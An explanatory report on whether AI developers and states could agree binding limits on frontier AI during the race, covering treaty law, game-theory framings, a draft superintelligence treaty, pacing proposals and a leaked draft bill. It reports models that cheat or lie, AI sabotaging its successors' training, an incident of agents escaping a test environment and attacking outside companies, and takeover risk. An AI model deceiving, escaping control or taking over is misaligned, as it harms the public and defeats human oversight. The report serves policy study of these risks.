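# Could AI developers and states agree a binding treaty while the race between labs continues?

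## What a treaty would bind and whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies compete for customers and investors, while governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for economic and military advantage. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies publicly called for slower development, which gave urgency to the old question of whether rivals in such a race could accept binding limits.

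A company or a state can think the race dangerous and still think it worse to slow down alone. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and in the April text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it blames a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is convenient for Anthropic, since it permits what is also profitable, and the company concedes in the same passage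 of the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Still, a pause by one careful company would leave the others free to carry on.

### Two races

The race between companies is about money. Connor Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their chiefs called for restraint. Even a chief executive who sincerely wants restraint must answer to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds the awkward fact that Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei set off the September calls, was winning the commercial race at the time.

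The race between states is about power. A day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that America led China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

People use each race as a reason to continue the other. In his answer, Trump gave China as the reason to leave American companies alone. Amodei wants the companies to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he too warned that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not develop the technology first.

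The companies also affect states' incentives. AI investment may reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, so a commercial slowdown at these few firms would probably hit the whole economy, as Martin points out. That gives the American government its own motive to keep them running. These companies also largely built the lead over China that Trump wants to keep.

A deal that covered only one of the races would therefore be fragile. If the American companies agreed among themselves to slow down, Washington could still tell them that China was catching up. If Washington and Beijing agreed but no law bound the companies, they could go on as before.

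### Who can sign

Companies cannot sign a treaty in the strict sense. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a "party" is a state that has consented to be bound by the treaty and for which it is in force. Article 26 requires parties to carry out a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from citing their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

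The United States has not ratified this Convention, though 118 states had done so by February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The Convention still arguably binds even states that have not joined it, because much of its text sets down older customary law, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a summary in a legal database.

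A later agreement, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), extends the rules to international organisations. It does not cover companies, because it defines an "international organization" as an intergovernmental one. It is also not in force, because it needs 35 states and only 32 of the 44 parties in the United Nations' record of ratifications are states. For AI, then, "treaty" means an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding in international law. There are three other ways to bind a company.

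**Domestic law.** If the United States and China signed a treaty capping the size of training runs, it would bind the two governments, and each would then need a law to bind the companies in its territory. Without that law, a company could exceed the cap without breaking any rule that applied to it. Its government would be in breach of the treaty, and could not use the legislature's failure to act as a defense. A country can also pass such a law without a treaty. Amodei's November essay sketches an American version, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think the government would have to write any industry consensus into law to ensure that nobody defects. But a law passed by only one country would not bind the other country's developers.

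**A contract or licence with a government** makes the limit a condition of something the company wants, such as permission to train a model or a share of public business. It binds only the company and that government, so a rival state cannot enforce it. The International Court of Justice considered a contract between a state and a company in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). Iran had signed an oil concession with the company in 1933, and in 1951 it passed laws to nationalise the industry. Britain took up the company's case and argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments, since the League of Nations had helped to broker it. The Court held that the concession was a contract to which Britain was not a party, and that it did not regulate relations between the two governments. By nine votes to five, the Court declared that it had no jurisdiction.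 On the same reasoning, an American licence that capped training would give China no claim if the company broke the cap or Washington quietly lifted it.

A **voluntary accord** is a public promise, by companies or governments, that no court can enforce. Anthropic's policy is one, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which by Amodei's account "advocated" outside evaluators for the whole industry, looks like another. Such promises can be made and withdrawn quickly. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and dropped the pledge to pause less than two and a half years later, simply by issuing a new version. Companies that promise one another to slow down may also face obstacles under competition law. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, and Leicht and Singer mention the argument that the president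 could use antitrust provisions against the companies.

### Why a deal may not hold

Even if the right parties signed, they would still face a commitment problem, because all would gain from a deal but none could trust the others to keep it once they could gain by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a simple model of two states that have agreed to hold back. In the model, a state is less tempted to leave when defecting early would improve its odds of winning only slightly, and when both states would lose a lot of protection against catastrophe if the race restarted.

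Game theorists have two standard ways of describing this kind of temptation, and for AI the difference between them matters a good deal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other side does. Racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races too. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of scenarios from game theory, includes a defence minister in this position. The minister's country and its main rival could both accept a strict, verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and keep rough parity, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limit.

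*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between states in the same way (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival races must lose. But the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries, and adding a large enough one would change the countries' incentives.

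If the winner may lose control of what it has built, the race may become an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side holds back if it is sure the other will. Neither side then gains much by racing past a rival that has stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if a race carries substantial risks even for the winner, every leading country has a strong incentive to avoid one, provided its government comes to understand those risks. Cooperation can still fail because holding back alone is the worst outcome, so a side that suspects the other of racing will race too.

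Anthropic's policy contains something close to an assurance game. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their precautions and to delay its own development until it has matched them. The weak point is that Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

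In an assurance game, good verification (the ways parties check that others are keeping an agreement) could sustain a deal almost by itself. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a side that knew for certain that its rival had stopped would still do better by racing unless some penalty or reward changed that. Martin describes the companies as seeing "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but then explains that neither wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other will not take advantage. That explanation fits the assurance game better, which is the more hopeful of the two. Whether it is accurate depends on how bad the companies and governments think a race would be for its winner, and the results of numerical models of the race depend on the same assumption.

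### What "while the race continues" could mean

Two people can disagree about whether a deal is possible during the race and simply have different deals in mind.

Rivals might negotiate while they race. Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider this kind of bargaining in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

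Rivals might instead cap one activity and compete on everything else, much as carmakers compete under common emissions rules. Amodei proposes an arrangement of this kind, called pacing, which would deliberately slow the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Amodei expects that this can be done without hurting commercial advantage or the American lead.

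The parties might instead sign only after the race has ended, because one side has won or both have given up. Trump came close to this view in September when he said that winning would itself help to address the risks. If a deal has to wait that long, the answer to this report's question is in effect no, because the treaty would come after the race, probably on the winner's terms.

Talks held while the race continues may well produce a cap on a single activity. But holding talks and agreeing a cap are different achievements, because rivals can talk for years without capping anything.

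### What a limit could cover

The industry has not agreed on what "paced" development would mean, and Leicht and Singer list that agreement first among the things that would have to happen. There are at least five candidate definitions.

Training compute, the chips and computing capacity used to make a model, has the advantage that legislators can specify it as a number, but that number becomes outdated. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed rules for the industry start with compute thresholds and would later move to capability, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall over time.

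A limit on capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, addresses the danger more directly. Such a limit requires testing models, and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

Outsiders can see the pace of releases more easily than either. But a rule about releases does not cover what a company runs internally, and according to Anthropic's policy, the near-term risk of sabotage by AI comes mainly from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves and that could tamper with the training of their successors.

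That points to a fourth candidate, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. It is what alarmed Amodei most this year, and the November essay calls for speed limits on it. Under its policy, Anthropic gauges it roughly by checking whether progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. But nobody can observe how fast the work would have gone without that help.

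Limits on military use differ again because governments themselves would have to give something up. Two states could ban fully autonomous strike drones, as in the defence minister's scenario, without changing the commercial race between their companies.

There are three main positions on these options. Some people want states to agree by treaty to stop training more capable models, or to slow down together, and to verify one another's compliance. Others, including Amodei, want to slow down in steps while rivals still compete, starting with what one company or one country can do and bringing in the rest as coordination becomes possible. A third group wants no binding limit, either because they think the danger is overblown or because they expect any limit to make America lose its lead. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, places the president and his allies in this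 group.

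## The case for a verified international halt or slowdown

People who want states to stop or slow frontier AI together worry most about superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Two groups have set out in detail how a deal might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers a long slowdown, which it calls Plan A. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes year by year how that slowdown might unfold.

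### Why one country's lead is too short

Developers train an AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody can give it a goal by editing the weights or say with certainty how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to align a superintelligence (to make its goals reliably match what people want) before somebody builds one. They argue that companies have not solved even much easier problems, since users can still trick models into giving answers that developers meant to block, and some models cheat on tasks or lie. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might take permanent control, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

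They offer this as an intuition and do not fully defend it. Their case does not require certainty, because they think a 10 percent chance of extinction is already far more risk than governments accept from, say, nuclear power. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such answers are guesses, but they show that the worry is common among researchers. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic, and says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions.

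On this view, making superintelligence safe would also take a long time. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that "many years of slowdown are required". He does not think researchers are a year or two from a solution, even if AI speeds up their work.

No country is far enough ahead to pause alone for many years without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries were free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So a halt has to begin with those two countries and then cover the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow the two leaders, some for access to AI infrastructure and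 some under threat of sanctions.

If all of this is right, the race between states is an assurance game. Scher and colleagues therefore call the incentive to cheat illusory, and much of their draft is about verification. But a government that expected to control its own superintelligence would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the draft treaty requires

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and not to impede reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

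Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can later admit others. A technical body runs the system from day to day. In an emergency, its director can tighten or loosen the numerical limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. All other states may join the treaty. Taiwan is an awkward case because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, but many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that already lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

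The central limits are in Article IV. They count the calculations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

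The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from before the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They describe their numbers as best guesses and set them low because too high a limit could be fatal.

Under Article V, each party must find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and bring it into declared facilities within 120 days. Owners keep their chips and may use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no hobbyists. The threshold also fits the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need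 about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how chips are used inside the declared facilities. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. The same articles put pressure on states outside the treaty, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could keep buying chips under supervision.

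Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and training methods that could escape monitoring. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under supervision, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Medical AI, robotics for specific tasks and other narrow applications would stay legal. Article IX requires each country to set up an agency to punish violations, and lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

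Article X addresses suspected cheating by offering whistleblowers asylum and allowing up to twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft protects from interference and gives all of the technical body's data. A country with concerns can also demand an explanation within five days under Article XI, and the Council can call for sanctions if it finds a violation.

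Article XII permits the most extreme enforcement measures. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, or there is no time for them, a party may sabotage another country's AI project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The threat is credible against a small state, but an attack by one nuclear power on another would risk war. An agreement between the US and China would therefore have to depend mostly on detecting violations and on a shared fear of superintelligence.

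The remaining articles cover how the treaty is updated and how states can leave it. The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need tightening (Article XIII), and the Council amends the text by consensus and reviews the treaty every three years (Article XIV). The treaty has no end date, but a state may withdraw with twelve months' notice. Under Article XV, it must first surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building weapons.

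They also admit that nobody is ready to sign all this, and Appendix C outlines a gradual start. The two heads of state would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. Only in the third stage would they negotiate the training ban and test ways to verify it. The full treaty comes fourth, followed by years of safety research and finally by superintelligence. The race between labs would continue for most of this path, which Appendix C leaves undated and presents as hypothetical, not as a recommendation.

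### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029. They declare their compute and open their data centres to audit. AI keeps improving slowly until it matches top human experts. Development pauses in 2035 and restarts in 2040, with superintelligence as the goal. The group thinks superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

The draft treaty would forbid publication of the most dangerous research. Plan A would instead make all AI research public, so that every government could see what was happening and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Plan A would also allow the supply of compute to keep growing. One benefit is that cheating would be less useful. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage over a huge declared supply, but it might be decisive if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

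To deter violations, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side leaves its data centres open to attack by the other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, which works because each side's weapons can survive a first strike and hit back. Since vulnerable data centres can't do that, each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis or a false alarm. Friedman does not think cooperation with China is impossible, and notes that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software work.

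The two camps are closer than their documents suggest. The AI Futures Project lists an indefinite halt like the one in the draft treaty as "Plan S", and in the discussion after its announcement, a co-author wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". The project worries that a halt would eventually collapse and the race would restart at full speed. Plan A is meant to make good use of whatever time the deal lasts.

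### A pause now, with a fallback

A deal in 2029 does not settle what to do now, a question Lifland addressed on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. He welcomed several of Amodei's proposals for American law, including embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. But he thought Amodei relied too heavily on what one country could do alone.

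Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States was serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down. This fallback is Plan B, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a company's summary of the scenario, describes more bluntly as sabotage.

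Lifland also estimates that milder measures would gain little time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, that wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try delays it by about two weeks, if the company keeps it up throughout, and putting off one large training run by six weeks delays it by two or three days. These figures are very uncertain, and they come from a group that already wanted a longer pause. Still, safety work that takes many years would need a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping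 the car.

Larsen and Dean (2026), from the same group, propose a larger interim measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, let an auditor check the figures, and shift most of it away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting that work to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

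People who want a global pause disagree about whether anyone should stop first. Alexander wants such a pause, and some of his writing went into Plan A, but in *Against SURA* (2026) he objects to asking careful companies to stop regardless of what others do. If no treaty follows, he argues, the best remaining hope is that a careful company holds the lead and uses it to work on safety, which a company that has already dropped out cannot do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a sensible pause would be conditional, with training resuming if nobody else stopped. Lifland's proposal has the same safeguard. But Irving concedes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend, and governments may be no better at it. American officials could disagree for months about whether a rival was "determined to race", while the lead that allowed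 them to pause ran out. Scher and colleagues mention that the nuclear treaty START took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

### What competition would remain

Both plans would end the contest to build the most capable model, but companies would still compete commercially. Under the draft treaty, they could keep selling their existing models, building products on them and training small or specialised ones. The technical body could also allow large training runs for uses such as self-driving cars. Chip companies would lose more, since the draft restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips.

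Plan A might even increase the number of competitors, because published research would help companies that are now far behind. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The cost would fall on today's leaders, whose valuations depend on staying ahead. Supporters of this position would allow talks and first steps while the race continues, but the race at the frontier would have to stop when the main limits took effect.

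### How many years, and who would agree to them

Nobody has calculated how long a halt should last. Scher and colleagues say five years might reduce the risk a great deal but still not be enough. They would plan for decades because leaders can end a long halt early, once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agree that their methods work. The day after *Plan A* came out, Larsen (2026) admitted to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. One contributor to the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan thought heavy limits on the supply of compute alone might provide 15 to 30 years.

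If the American lead is about six months, the United States would need a deal with China whether the safety problem takes two years to solve or twenty. The length of time matters much more for the kind of deal. Two governments might trust each other's inspectors for two years, but a twenty-year treaty would have to last through several American presidencies and probably a change of leadership in Beijing.

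A critic could answer that AI will soon do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work, but they object that an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. This is a good reason not to rely on automating the research, but it does not show that the research needs decades.

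Political will is the weaker premise. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough as of mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They list among the drawbacks of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which President Trump wants to keep. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that a staged start lets governments take steps that require little sacrifice in the meantime. This may be true, but it makes the plan depend entirely on persuading the leaders.

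A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American politicians will have come to see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem. The reader argued that a government that believed this might simply take over the AI companies. The announcement describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for".

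Timing is also a problem. Leaders are most likely to act after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, but the draft treaty works only if they act before dangerous systems exist. Once a company has trained such a system, inspectors must monitor how people use it as well as what companies train, which is far more intrusive. The draft assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to speed up AI research. But in the November 2026 essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei expects that models may be able to build their own successors "in the near future".

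### How long a research ban could last

The research ban has to hold for as long as the halt does, which would be hard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times what anyone may use without supervision. By a rough calculation, at that rate researchers would close this hundredfold gap in a little over four years. People with sixteen chips could then legally and unobserved train a model in a week that is as capable as the largest the draft now permits. For the gap to last twenty years, the ban would have to limit efficiency gains to about 26 percent a year.

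The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips is probably easy and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because so few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and believe that only hundreds of them are critical. They add that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. This makes a large secret programme hard to staff. But they concede that a handful of people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. An American ban might also fail in court. The closest precedent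 is a law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, and courts have never definitively ruled on whether that law violates free speech.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter wanted to go further than the group and punish researchers for spreading new ideas. A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to them if there was political will and the harms could be reduced. Another participant thought secrecy itself could be dangerous. If only American and Chinese officials learned of a method that needed very little compute, each government could use it without the other's knowledge, and inspectors would have nothing left to inspect. The commenter who proposed the restrictions agreed that such a discovery would still probably end in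 extinction within three years, but defended the restrictions as a way to delay it.

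## The case for slowing in steps while rivals still compete

Employees of several AI companies made a milder proposal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

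The open letter's signatories wanted governments to prepare ways of coordinating later, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could support their request without changing its plans for its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was about as cautious that month, telling a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

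### Three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposes that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access to its work. With their governments' help, frontier developers in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei expects some of these steps to be much harder than others and does not insist on their order.

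Only the step on evaluators has clearly begun. Anthropic committed itself to it in September, and in October agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, examine its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This has already been useful. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy uses as a rough gauge of recursive self-improvement. But the step isn't legally binding on anyone, so Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

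The wider steps have produced less. The White House Accord is the closest that companies in democracies have come to coordinating, and it is also voluntary. On coordination with authoritarian governments, Amodei welcomes the White House's moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may be valuable in a crisis, but it would not place any limits on AI development.

### What changed after 2023

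Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Researchers can now observe the behaviour they worry about. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

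Two developments changed his mind about speed. The first was faster progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building AI. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies.

The argument about extra time is good, and supporters of a halt could accept nearly all of it, but they disagree with Amodei about how much time is needed. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough, whereas Amodei is hopeful about one or two. He also thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong about this, a modest slowdown only delays the disaster.

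### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to build AI despite the danger by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because those practices help it compete. In his November essay, he says that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

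Amodei concedes that setting a good example works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade-off, because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits.

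Rivals do copy some things. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with a delay. Anthropic's history suggests that companies are less likely to follow an example of restraint when doing so would lose them their lead, since it dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals had made no such promise. This is a reason to doubt that a race to the top can produce a slowdown without a law, and by November Amodei was asking for such a law.

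### What the other companies promised

In September, the four biggest AI developers all backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their commitments varied a great deal.

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman backed his words with the promise to admit evaluators, and said that OpenAI might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI三大死敌罕见联手！* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed that day, but mentions no specific promise from either. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed.

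On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that they propose no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind called for strict limits the same day.

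These statements make a law politically easier to pass, because a senator can now quote the companies in favour of one. But they do not bind the companies, and a chief executive gives up nothing by writing three words on social media.

### The draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could act (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

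Independent evaluators would assess the companies and notify the department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Hashim (2026) sets out their complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, including that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete for customers by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

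The court procedure drew the angriest response. Judges would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. They would have to weigh how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require them to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to block a model than it is now.

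Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set its own standards, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. That is an odd choice for a company that thinks AI may soon start building itself. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security inside AI companies, models that escape and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's older proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company may circulate a bill that falls short of its ideal, but he was troubled that Anthropic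 had offered these terms as a starting point as late as September. The company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

### Five principles for a law

Six weeks later, Amodei published a much stronger set of principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026) reports them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

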